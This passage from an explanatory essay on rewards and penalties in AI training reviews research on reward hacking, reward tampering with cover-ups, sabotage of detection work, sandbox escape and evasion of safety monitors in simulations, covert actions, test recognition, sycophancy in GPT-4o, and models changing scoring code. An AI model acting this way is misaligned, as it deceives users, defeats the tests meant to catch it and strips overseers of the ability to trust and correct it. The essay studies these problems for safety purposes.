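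Other readers recognised a technique that engineers sometimes use, in which they generate responses with a helpful instruction and then train a model on them without it, so that the model behaves as if the instruction were always there. Some of the instruction's influence was therefore likely to survive, but it was unusual for it to survive after the researchers had thrown out every response in which the model did what the instruction encouraged.

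One commenter also separated two claims that Turner's description combines. Training on a written line of reasoning fairly clearly makes that reasoning more common. It is less clear that training strengthens the internal computation that produced the answer, because an update makes whatever change most easily raises the probability of the written words. The experiment supports the first claim much better than the second, and Turner says his prediction was not very precise. Azarbal agreed that training on the answers alone, without the reasoning, would be a useful further test.

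The experiment is a good counterexample to the idea that rewarding only good outcomes will make a system behave well. A designer who checks only the final program would give all 146 responses full marks.

### When learned cheating spreads

Azarbal's models learned to cheat more on the same kind of task. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks can also begin to misbehave in quite different ways. In the study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues took a model that had only learned to predict text and gave it information about ways to cheat. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train its products, choosing tasks with known loopholes. For example, a program could exit with a success signal before any test had run.

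The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that it also began to deceive people and sabotage work, although its training had rewarded neither. It cooperated with fictional criminals and pretended to share its developers' values. When the researchers asked it to help write software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

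Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but the model still misbehaved on longer tasks with software tools. The effects of rewarding good conduct thus carried over less widely than the effects of rewarding cheating.

The researchers then changed the instructions but not the reward. When they added a line to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* also reports that the instruction almost eliminated blatant misbehaviour. When the model was strictly told not to cheat but learned to do so anyway, it became more likely to lie and sabotage.

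One plausible explanation is that, in the text a model is trained on, people who break rules often lie as well. Rewarding the model for cheating against instructions may therefore strengthen a general pattern of dishonest conduct. If the instructions permit the cheat, the same action fits a pattern of following instructions. Other explanations may also fit, but it is hard to attribute the spread to the reward alone, because the models were rewarded for the same actions and learned different things from them.

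### Changing the instruction instead of the reward

Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested it in four settings by training models to imitate flawed examples. In one setting, every example was a program that passed a visible test because it contained the expected answer, but failed other tests. The researchers added a request for code that worked only on the visible test, then trained a Qwen model on these examples. When given ordinary requests afterwards, the model hacked less and wrote more correct programs than a model trained on the same examples without the added request. With two of the four wordings they tried, it also wrote more correct programs than it had before training. Wichers and colleagues think it had learned to follow instructions and write valid code even from these flawed examples.

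The method also worked in a case much like CoinRun. A model learned to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, but in the training data, reviews that mentioned ambience always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less. The model could therefore look for mentions of ambience instead of judging whether the reviewer was pleased, just as the agent could run right instead of seeking the coin. The researchers reversed this pattern in the test, so the shortcut gave wrong answers. Telling the model during training to give ambience reviews higher scores prevented most of the loss in accuracy.

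The softmax calculation for policy gradients may explain part of this. Training a model to imitate a response raises that response's score in proportion to 1 minus its current probability. If a model would hack 5% of the time after an ordinary request and 90% of the time after a request to hack, the increases are proportional to 0.95 and 0.10. Because the request to hack already makes hacking likely, training should change the model's general habits less. Azarbal and colleagues did the reverse by removing an instruction that had made the suspicious reasoning more natural.

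This fits the finding that instructions which produced more of the bad behaviour before training usually gave better protection. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they examined. The exception was the Qwen programming model. None of the instructions made it hack before training, but they still protected it, so the calculation is at best part of the explanation.

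Small changes in wording can affect how well the method works. In a mathematics task, telling a model to "behave" as if a user's answer was correct protected it from becoming too agreeable, but the same instruction with "respond" worked much less well. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports that the unwanted behaviour can come back. Its models, trained on insecure code, rarely misbehaved under normal conditions, but an instruction such as "You are evil" easily brought the misbehaviour out. The models had apparently still learned the behaviour, but the training had tied it to certain instructions.

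Wichers and colleagues tested only supervised training, so the evidence that the technique works in reinforcement learning comes mainly from Anthropic's study. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic has confirmed that it uses the technique to train Claude. If the technique works in reinforcement learning, designers can limit the harm from a faulty reward before they find the fault. They still have to guess roughly what the model will do wrong so that they can mention it in the instruction.

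### Eighty tasks with loopholes

Anthropic returned to the question in August 2026, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 exploitable reinforcement learning environments from its own training work. Models had cheated in some of these environments during real training runs, and reviewers had found loopholes in the others.

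The model came to pursue high scores strongly and would do potentially harmful things to get them. In simulated security exercises, it broke out of its permitted area and attacked other simulated systems. It would also tamper with its own reward function, give dangerous advice to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly try to get around safety monitoring. Another language model simulated the results of its actions in these exercises, so nothing real was at risk. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several models that Anthropic had released.

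Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself gives good evidence that this training made it worse. The comparison alone can't show whether the loopholes or the extra training on difficult tasks caused the change. But the result is consistent with the 2025 study, in which changing how the instructions described cheating greatly altered the outcome.

Anthropic had also seen unwanted behaviour carry over in an ordinary training run. The instructions in some training environments mentioned a reviewer. In February 2026, the company noticed that a model called Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that didn't mention one. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from before this behaviour appeared, discarding three days of training, and changed the environments.

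Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to the unauthorised access, but says they were not the only cause. In a later assessment, it could not identify a single root cause. The experiment shows that training on loopholes can produce behaviour of this kind, but does not show that it did so in those incidents.

### Does the policy pursue reward itself?

A model that cheats on a test may be pursuing a passed test, a grader's approval or the reward computed in training. These usually go together, so its behaviour seldom shows which one it is pursuing. In 2025 Turner restated his position with this in mind. He distinguished specification gaming, in which a system finds an unintended way to complete a task (such as writing the expected answers into a program), from reward optimisation, in which it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake. Turner said his 2022 essay had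 been about reward optimisation, and that the hacking people had seen so far was almost entirely specification gaming.

Reward tampering is the clearest form of reward optimisation to test, because the system has to change the mechanism that computes or records its reward. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested it in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a language model on increasingly serious ways to earn undeserved reward, from agreeing with a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave the model access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward, a situation it had not met in training.

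The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of these it also altered the tests that might have revealed the change. A similar model without the special training never changed its reward in 100,000 trials. At a rate of one in 730, it would have done so about 137 times, so the difference was not luck. (Turner gives the result as 8 in 33,000, which is closer to the number of cover-ups than to the number of changes.)

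Denison and colleagues consider it a warning that minor forms of gaming led to any tampering at all. Turner thinks the result supports his view, because the model rarely took an easy opportunity to raise its reward. Both readings are reasonable, because the result shows that rewarded gaming can carry over to tampering, but a system that reliably preferred reward would have tampered far more often. However, a low rate of tampering doesn't rule out other kinds of reward optimisation, since a system can choose its actions to get reward without changing the code that computes it.

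Turner now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022. He had argued that models would have no thoughts of reward for training to strengthen, but he has withdrawn that argument because language models already know the concept. He also suspects that models may imitate a stereotype in their training text, that clever AI systems always try to get reward. Preliminary work by Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, makes this plausible. They found that training a model on documents that discuss reward hacking by Claude, without demonstrating it, could increase or decrease how often the model hacked.

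Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimiser, and he has set out what would prove him wrong. A credible published result would have to show a system that chooses more reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, when it cannot have both. The preference would have to come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or examples of doing so. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal, by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it. A further test is whether the result would hold without the influence of stereotypes about AI.

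### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The strongest evidence from 2026 against Turner's view comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The study defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

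Researchers can ask a model what it was trying to do, or read the reasoning it wrote before acting. But a model that writes about getting a high reward may only mean doing well, or may be repeating something it read about AI. Researchers can also tell the model in a prompt what the grader wants, but the model may recognise that it is being tested. In one case, a model said it should choose what users wanted because graders would reward that choice.

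The researchers instead trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor. If a model follows its grader's preferences, the two copies should behave differently.

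The models came from different stages in the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. This part of the training was meant to improve o3's abilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

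The late model was usually honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the documents said OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. Someone who tested only that copy might have concluded it valued keeping promises.

Reward-seeking also rose in a broader set of 14 programming tests, where the documents concerned harmless style choices, such as which quotation mark to use. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers. When the documents described a disagreement that did not involve a grader, the models' choices changed comparatively little. This makes it unlikely that the trend arose only because later models were better at absorbing documents. The strength of the trend varied from test to test.

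Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, with a version trained to reward-hack. The original shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version trained to hack shifted by 86. This fits Anthropic's finding that training on loopholes can lead a model to pursue high scores more generally.

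These results favour Christiano's argument that selecting for high scores can produce policies that aim for high scores, but they do not meet Turner's conditions. In the promise experiment, the model chose between honesty and finishing the task, so it never had to give up the task for reward. It also did not interfere with the reward signal. In tests aimed more directly at reward-seeking, the o3 models took actions directed at the grader in 39–42% of cases, well below 70%. Højmark and colleagues do not try to distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks approval for some other purpose, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

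Anthropic's model from August 2026 comes closer to meeting the condition about the signal, because reinforcement learning in real environments had made it willing to tamper with its reward function. It showed this willingness in some simulations, but that does not establish that it would choose reward over a finished task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. Turner's prediction has therefore not failed, although it looks less secure than when he made it.

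His conditions are also stricter than designers need in practice. An office robot that broke promises whenever it expected the inspector to approve would be a serious problem, even if it never touched the scoring equipment. As long as the inspector wants the same things as the designers, this robot and one that follows the designers' wishes will leave equally tidy rooms. To tell the robots apart, the designers would have to convince each one that the inspector had started to reward something else, and see what it did.

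## What penalties do

Suppose the office robot's designers discover that it has been hiding broken cups behind a curtain, and they start to penalise hiding. This fits Turner's modest claim that it is better to penalise the obviously bad as well as reward the obviously good. But penalties could work badly even if rewards work well. Thorndike came to trust punishment less than reward. A penalty makes one action less likely, and because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, others must become more likely, but the penalty contains no information about which ones should.

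### What replaces the penalised action

In the earlier example of a policy with three equally likely actions, a penalty for one raised the other two equally. Trained policies seldom have such even habits. Suppose the robot faces a cup behind a vase. It reaches over the vase half the time, stands still 40% of the time and goes round 10% of the time. A policy-gradient update that penalises reaching over raises the score of each other action in proportion to its current probability. With a step size of 1 and a penalty of 1, the update has these effects:

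| Action | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches over the vase | 50% | −0.5 | 30% |
| Stands still | 40% | +0.4 | 59% |
| Goes round the vase | 10% | +0.1 | 11% |

The robot will break fewer vases, but mostly because it will stand still more often. A single reward of 1 for going round would have raised the probability of that action from 10% to 30%, although the robot has to try it before it can earn the reward. Penalties alone therefore work best when the policy's next most likely action is a good one.

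### Learning only from mistakes

A language model that gets a mathematics problem wrong may still have a correct solution among its other likely answers. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested whether penalties alone could get a model to produce such solutions. They trained Qwen models on 7,500 problems, with eight attempts at each. A program scored each attempt +1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong. One copy learned only from its correct attempts and another only from its wrong ones. Training usually subtracts the average score from each score, but the researchers turned this off for these copies because it would have left them nothing to learn from.

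They measured how many test problems each copy solved in one attempt, and how many it solved at least once in 256 attempts. The second figure falls if a model loses the variety in its answers. These are the percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test and on AIME 2025, a harder competition:

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
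| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, using PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, with rewards at a tenth of their weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, the copy of the model trained only with penalties for wrong answers improved almost as much as the copy trained with PPO on both rewards and penalties. Its answers also stayed varied, while the copy trained only on correct attempts could no longer solve some problems it had solved before. Rewarding one solution lowers the probability of every other response, including other correct solutions. Penalising a wrong answer spreads probability over the alternatives the model already favours. The penalty hardly changes the probability of words in the wrong answer that were almost certain, as many ordinary grammatical words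 are, so the model keeps its ability to write.

Results with a second model, Qwen3-4B, suggest that the penalties mostly brought out existing ability. This model can reason at length before answering or skip that step, and the researchers trained it with that step turned off. Training only on wrong attempts brought its MATH score to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it already achieved when it reasoned at length. Training only on correct attempts did not improve it.

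The rise above the untrained score is weak evidence by itself, because Shao and colleagues got large gains from the same Qwen2.5-Math model with random rewards. Comparisons between the trained copies are more informative, though AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems. Zhu and colleagues also tested only Qwen models. When they continued penalty-only training for hundreds of updates, performance fell, but keeping rewards at a tenth of their weight prevented this. The evidence therefore supports giving penalties more weight than rewards on such problems, but not dropping rewards.

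Which mistakes are penalised may matter too. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that models learn much more from near misses than from random wrong answers. This is plausible, since a model gains little from ruling out an answer it would almost never give.

### Too small or too large

The size of a penalty can be hard to choose, as the rubbish robot example shows. The careful policy described earlier earns more than the hasty one only if the penalty for a breakage exceeds 5. But if the penalty exceeds 2, a robot as clumsy as the beginner described earlier earns more by standing still. No fixed penalty is both large enough to make the careful policy better for a skilled robot and small enough to make acting worthwhile for a beginner.

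Experiments in safe reinforcement learning, which studies how to train systems without unacceptable harm, have shown the same difficulty. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but was penalised for leaving a narrower safe area. When the researchers gave the penalty a weight of 1, the robot pursued the reward and incurred huge penalties. When they raised the weight to 5, the robot avoided the penalties but never learned to earn any reward.

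Later work has not found a penalty size that suits every task. *ROSARL* (2023) notes that an expert has to set the penalties for each new environment, and *CSPO* (2026) warns that large ones can make training noisier and behaviour too cautious. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight penalties between 0.3 and 1,000 in each of several environments to find the largest that preserved at least 75% of the return earned without a penalty. In one environment, even 0.3 was too large.

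### Letting the computer adjust the penalty

Constrained methods replace the choice of a penalty with the choice of a limit. The designer decides how much of a bad outcome is acceptable, and the computer looks for the policy with the highest return that stays within that limit:

maximise J_R while keeping J_C ≤ d

J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected cost, such as the number of breakages per room, and *d* is the limit. A common way to solve this is to train the policy on the reward minus λ times the cost, and to adjust λ as training goes on:

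λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The number η controls how quickly λ changes. Suppose the limit is one breakage per hundred rooms and η is 10. If the robot breaks five things per hundred rooms, λ rises by 10 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.4. If it later breaks one thing in two hundred rooms, λ falls by 0.05. The penalty can therefore stay below 2 while the robot learns to pick up rubbish, then rise above 5 once it is skilled.

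*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) compared fixed and adjusted penalties on six simulated robots. The robots earned reward mainly for moving forward, but their average torque, the turning force of their motors, was supposed to stay below 25%. Each table entry gives the reward, then the torque in brackets.

| Robot | No penalty | Fixed at 0.1 | Fixed at 100 | Adjusted |
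|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 2,990 (38%) | 0 (14%) | −2 (14%) | 1,547 (27%) |
| Hopper | 2,611 (32%) | 866 (16%) | 329 (14%) | 1,139 (26%) |
| Swimmer | 94 (30%) | 17 (33%) | 12 (2%) | 73 (24%) |
| Ant | 1,313 (37%) | 1,012 (17%) | 957 (17%) | 1,032 (15%) |
| Humanoid | 617 (29%) | 1,152 (29%) | 119 (31%) | 606 (24%) |
| Walker | 3,364 (25%) | 824 (14%) | 266 (18%) | 592 (25%) |

A fixed penalty of 0.1 worked well for the ant, but with it the half-cheetah earned no reward, and the swimmer lost most of its reward and still exceeded the limit. A much smaller penalty of 0.00001 left all six robots above the limit. The adjusted penalty kept every robot below the limit or within two percentage points of it, and it usually left them with more reward than the fixed penalties that met the limit. The walker, however, was just within the limit without any penalty, and the adjusted penalty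 reduced its reward by more than four-fifths.

A method that adjusts the penalty during training aims to meet the limit by the end, but may break it before then. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, the four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, then exceeded it because the penalty could not rise fast enough. Starting with a very high penalty kept a simpler simulated agent safe but greatly reduced its reward. The paper's own method, which calculates a new penalty at every update, stayed much closer to the limit. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) reports that adjusted penalties can swing up and down, depending on the speed of adjustment. In *SHAPO* (2026), the balance between safety and performance still depended on the starting penalty.

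*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) adjusts the penalty much as a thermostat adjusts a building's heating, with the cost limit in place of the desired temperature. This way of correcting badly chosen penalties comes from control theory, as does the practice of maximising total reward.

### How people reward and punish

People who give rewards and penalties may not intend them as points for the learner to collect. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to reach a house by a path without walking through the garden. Each participant saw 24 moves, each by a different dog, and responded to each move on a scale from a mild electric shock, through scolding and praise, to several treats. The researchers coded these responses from −1 to +1.

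They then added up the feedback for a six-step loop in which a dog follows the path towards the house, turns back through the garden and returns to its starting point. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants, with an average of +1.20. A dog that maximised total feedback could collect more by repeating this loop than by entering the house, which would end the episode. Yet 92% of participants said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing. Participants apparently expected dogs to care about later rewards, but didn't notice that their own feedback made the loop worthwhile.

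Seventeen of the participants rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 tended to praise any step on the path, even a step away from the house, so a dog could have collected praise by pacing back and forth. In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight game days. They gave smaller rewards as it improved, but when the researchers made it walk the loop on the last day, 24 of the 37 still gave it more reward than punishment overall.

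Ho and colleagues conclude that most people use rewards and punishments to comment on actions. A learner that interprets them this way can learn the route, but one that adds them up may learn to walk in circles, like Randløv and Alstrøm's cyclist. People punished the actions they should have, but too lightly to cancel the rewards. The dogs' moves were scripted, so the experiment shows that a learner could exploit the feedback, not that real dogs would. An engineer who collects such feedback can treat it as a judgement of each action instead of adding it up.

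### When the monitor misses some of the cheating

The torque penalties had an advantage because a simulator measured every bad outcome. If an inspector checks only a random quarter of the robot's rooms, the designers can make up for the missed breakages by multiplying the penalty by four. But if the inspector checks every room and never looks behind the curtain, the robot is never penalised for hiding cups there, however large the designers make the penalty.

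In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied monitors with blind spots of this kind. They trained Qwen3-8B on number puzzles in which it could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by cheating in several ways, only one of which the monitor detected. Without a penalty, the model learned to use the detectable cheat most of the time. With a penalty, it stopped using that cheat but used undetected ones in about 26% of its responses. Before this training, it had cheated in any way in only 4.7% of responses.

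The size of the penalty made little difference. This makes sense because once detectable cheating stops, the penalty has nothing left to apply to, while undetected cheating still earns the full reward. A developer who relied on the monitor might conclude that the model had stopped cheating.

The researchers, advised by Turner among others, proposed using the monitor to decide which part of the network learns from a response, rather than whether to penalise it. They added two small groups of neurons, one to keep and one to discard. When the monitor flagged a response, training changed only the group to be discarded. Otherwise, training changed both. They also trained the group to be kept on separate programming tasks without loopholes. After training, they removed the group to be discarded, hoping this would also remove most of what the model had learned about cheating.

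Before the removal, the model used the detectable cheat in up to 38% of its responses. Afterwards, cheating of any kind appeared in only 1.6%. The model's success on a version of the puzzles that allowed no cheating rose from 60% to 79% according to one table, although the text gives a smaller gain of about 16 percentage points. The model probably cheated so little afterwards because detectable cheating had continued to earn the reward during training, so it gained little by finding another kind.

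Six smaller experiments with a 135-million-parameter model gave similar results. However, the method often produced a model that was worse at the intended task than one trained with penalties. It also can't help if a model cheats in every response, because training then has no honest solutions to strengthen. In one of the small experiments, the model cheated about 60% of the time when the researchers swapped the detectable and undetectable forms. Ward and colleagues chose tasks in which penalties were known to fail and did not measure how often penalties fail in practice. Their monitors followed simple rules, while a company might use a language model with less predictable blind spots.

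A penalty may still be the better choice when the monitor is accurate. The researchers suggest that developers with several monitors could use some to penalise and others to guide learning.

### Training against covert actions

Penalties are especially hard to judge when the bad behaviour is concealment. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an attempt by OpenAI and Apollo Research to reduce covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. The researchers worried that a model punished for deception might only learn to avoid being caught. They therefore gave two of OpenAI's reasoning models written principles, including a ban on covert actions and a duty to report them, and trained the models to reason about these principles before acting.

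The researchers tested the models in more than 180 environments that differed from those used in training. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though some serious failures remained. In a separate test based on realistic ChatGPT conversations, where a model might claim to have finished work it had not done, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two tests measured deception differently, and OpenAI does not fully understand why the second improvement was smaller.

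One possible reason is that the models recognised some of the tests, which they did more often after the training. Covert actions increased when the researchers edited a model's reasoning to remove the idea that it was being tested, and decreased when they added that idea. But for recognition to explain all of o3's improvement, o3 would have had to recognise about 97% of the tests after training and behave perfectly in all of those, assuming it had recognised none before and its behaviour otherwise stayed the same. The training probably did reduce covert actions, but the thirtyfold reduction measured in the tests may overstate the change in ordinary use.

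OpenAI's account doesn't compare the written principles with a plain penalty, so it is unclear how much the principles helped. Developers usually train a model until its unwanted outputs disappear, but the model can produce the same test results whether it has become honest or better at hiding its dishonesty. OpenAI therefore urges developers to keep models' written reasoning available as evidence and to avoid training that would make that reasoning less trustworthy.

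## Language models trained and deployed by AI companies

AI companies use rewards on a larger scale than anyone else, and they see how the resulting models behave with hundreds of millions of users. The rewards have made their models much better at following instructions and solving problems. But one model they released flattered its users, and agents they trained broke into another company's computers to learn how a test would score them.

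### From following instructions to solving problems

OpenAI's InstructGPT, published in 2022, established RLHF as a standard way to train chatbots. Its predecessor, GPT-3, had learned only to continue text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. To make InstructGPT, OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had written, then applied RLHF using PPO and people's rankings of answers.

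Human raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks that called for using only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters also preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only to imitate human-written answers. This comparison is the best evidence that the rewards helped, because both models had learned from the same examples.

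The reward also made InstructGPT produce more toxic text than GPT-3 did when someone explicitly asked for it. OpenAI had told the people ranking answers during training to put helpfulness to the user first.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it trained using automatic checks instead of a learned judge. Responses earned reward for a correct final answer or code that passed its tests, and for following a required format. The model went straight from general training on text to reinforcement learning, without training on worked examples in between. Its single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It also began to write longer responses and check its own work, although DeepSeek did not specifically reward either behaviour.

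DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model at this stage because it had found that such models could lead to reward hacking in large training runs. But its automatic checks did not measure how easy the reasoning was to follow, and R1-Zero wrote in a hard-to-read mixture of languages. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added several thousand readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered accuracy, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result.

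### New abilities or more dependable ones

R1-Zero's improvement could mean that the rewards taught it to solve new problems, or that they made it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Models trained on verifiable rewards did better than their starting models with one attempt, but the starting models solved more of the problems when given up to hundreds of attempts. Most of the trained models' solutions were ones the starting models could already write.

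An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of its attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% and never solves the second. Its average accuracy has risen from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the trained model can solve only the first, while the original model would almost certainly solve both, since its chance of solving the second at least once is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar loss when they trained a Qwen model only on its correct attempts.

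Many attempts also give a model many chances to guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model guessing uniformly at random would be right at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Another group therefore counted a solution only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that measure, the trained models kept their lead even with many attempts. However, the researchers used a language model to judge the reasoning, and it could have made mistakes.

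Researchers at Nvidia objected instead that earlier experiments had not trained models for long enough or on enough kinds of task. After much longer training, their small model solved some problems that its starting version had failed on every attempt. The results may therefore differ partly because the experiments used different amounts of training. Neither result settles what happens in the much larger models that companies now sell.

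The distinction may not matter much to chatbot users, who will not read 256 solutions to find the right one and so benefit from a model that gets it right the first time. It matters more to a company whose model never solves certain problems. A reward for correct answers cannot help with those, so the company may need worked examples from people or from a stronger model.

### When approval became part of the reward

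In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and found that it had become sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. One update added a reward based on whether users had clicked a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. This feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

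A new reward can change which answer wins even if the old reward still favours the better one. The following scores are invented:

| Answer | Main reward | User approval | Total with weights of 80% and 20% | Total with weights of 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

In this example, the flattering answer earns more reward once approval has more than a third of the weight. Below that, the approval reward is harmless in this comparison and might help the model avoid answers that are unpleasant to read, so an engineer who tested it at 20% of the weight would have no reason to remove it.

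OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, and most of the results were good. None of the tests specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines for the model discouraged it. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The measures OpenAI uses in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so the trial had much of the same flaw as the new reward. The office robot's designers would have the same problem if they checked the robot's work by reading the bin sensor again.

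Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. It now says it will block a release over behaviour problems even when the measurements look good.

The thumbs-up reward was one of several changes in the update. Others involved newer data and the model's memory of past conversations, and OpenAI found that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company described it as an early assessment and did not report training the same update without the new reward, so the size of the reward's effect remains unknown.

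OpenAI's first remedy, on the Sunday after the release, was to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation, rather than the reward. This removed much of the harm while the company prepared to restore the old model. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised changes to training and more safeguards.

### A reward for goblins

OpenAI traced a less harmful habit to a training reward, with better evidence. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often than before and "gremlin" 52% more often, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found the cause a few months later, when a new model mentioned the creatures even more.

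ChatGPT then let users choose a "Nerdy" personality, which told the model to be playful and enthusiastic. This personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as other responses. The instruction to be playful could explain part of the difference.

OpenAI therefore compared how each training reward had scored responses to the same task that did and did not mention goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the responses that mentioned these creatures. The designers had meant to reward a playful style, but mentions of goblins had apparently counted as a sign of one.

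The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions, even though the reward applied only to responses with them. As training went on, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in both. OpenAI had also reused some of its models' responses as examples for later supervised training, so the next model could learn to mention goblins from a rewarded response before receiving any reward itself.

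OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered mentions of creatures out of its training data. But it had already started training GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor even though it never had a Nerdy personality. Removing the reward did not undo what earlier models had learned from it, or what later models had learned from the earlier models' examples, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to discourage mentions of goblins.

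This is stronger evidence about the effect of a reward than the sycophancy case, because OpenAI identified the reward signal, compared responses to the same tasks and tracked the habit through training. But it did not report training two models that differed only in whether they had the reward. The reuse of responses also makes it hard to tell how much of the habit's spread came directly from reinforcement learning.

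The goblin habit was also unusually easy to investigate, because OpenAI could count a word in millions of responses and its employees found the habit funny enough to report. A reward that made the model slightly too confident about medicine would be harder to investigate, because there would be no single word to search for.

### Cheating on tests that gave no reward

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in June 2025 that models from several developers cheated on its programming and research tasks. The models sometimes changed the code that scored them, or found the answer that code used to check their work. The report, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), focuses on OpenAI's o3.

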